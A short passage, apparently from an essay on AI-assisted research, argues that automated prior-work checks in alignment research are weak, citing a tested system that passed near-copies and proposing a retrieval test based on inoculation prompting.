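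Searching for earlier work helps only if the search is good enough and people do it before they publish. The system that Gupta and Pruthi tested had its own check for earlier work, which removed only about 1% of proposals and passed documents that the experts later scored as direct copies. Newer models are probably better at this, but earlier work is harder to find in alignment than in mathematics. An Erdős problem gives the search a precise target, whereas an alignment proposal may share its mechanism with a paper that states a different problem in different words. Researchers could test a model by describing the mechanism of inoculation prompting, without the name, and seeing whether the model finds the 2023 paper on security vectors.
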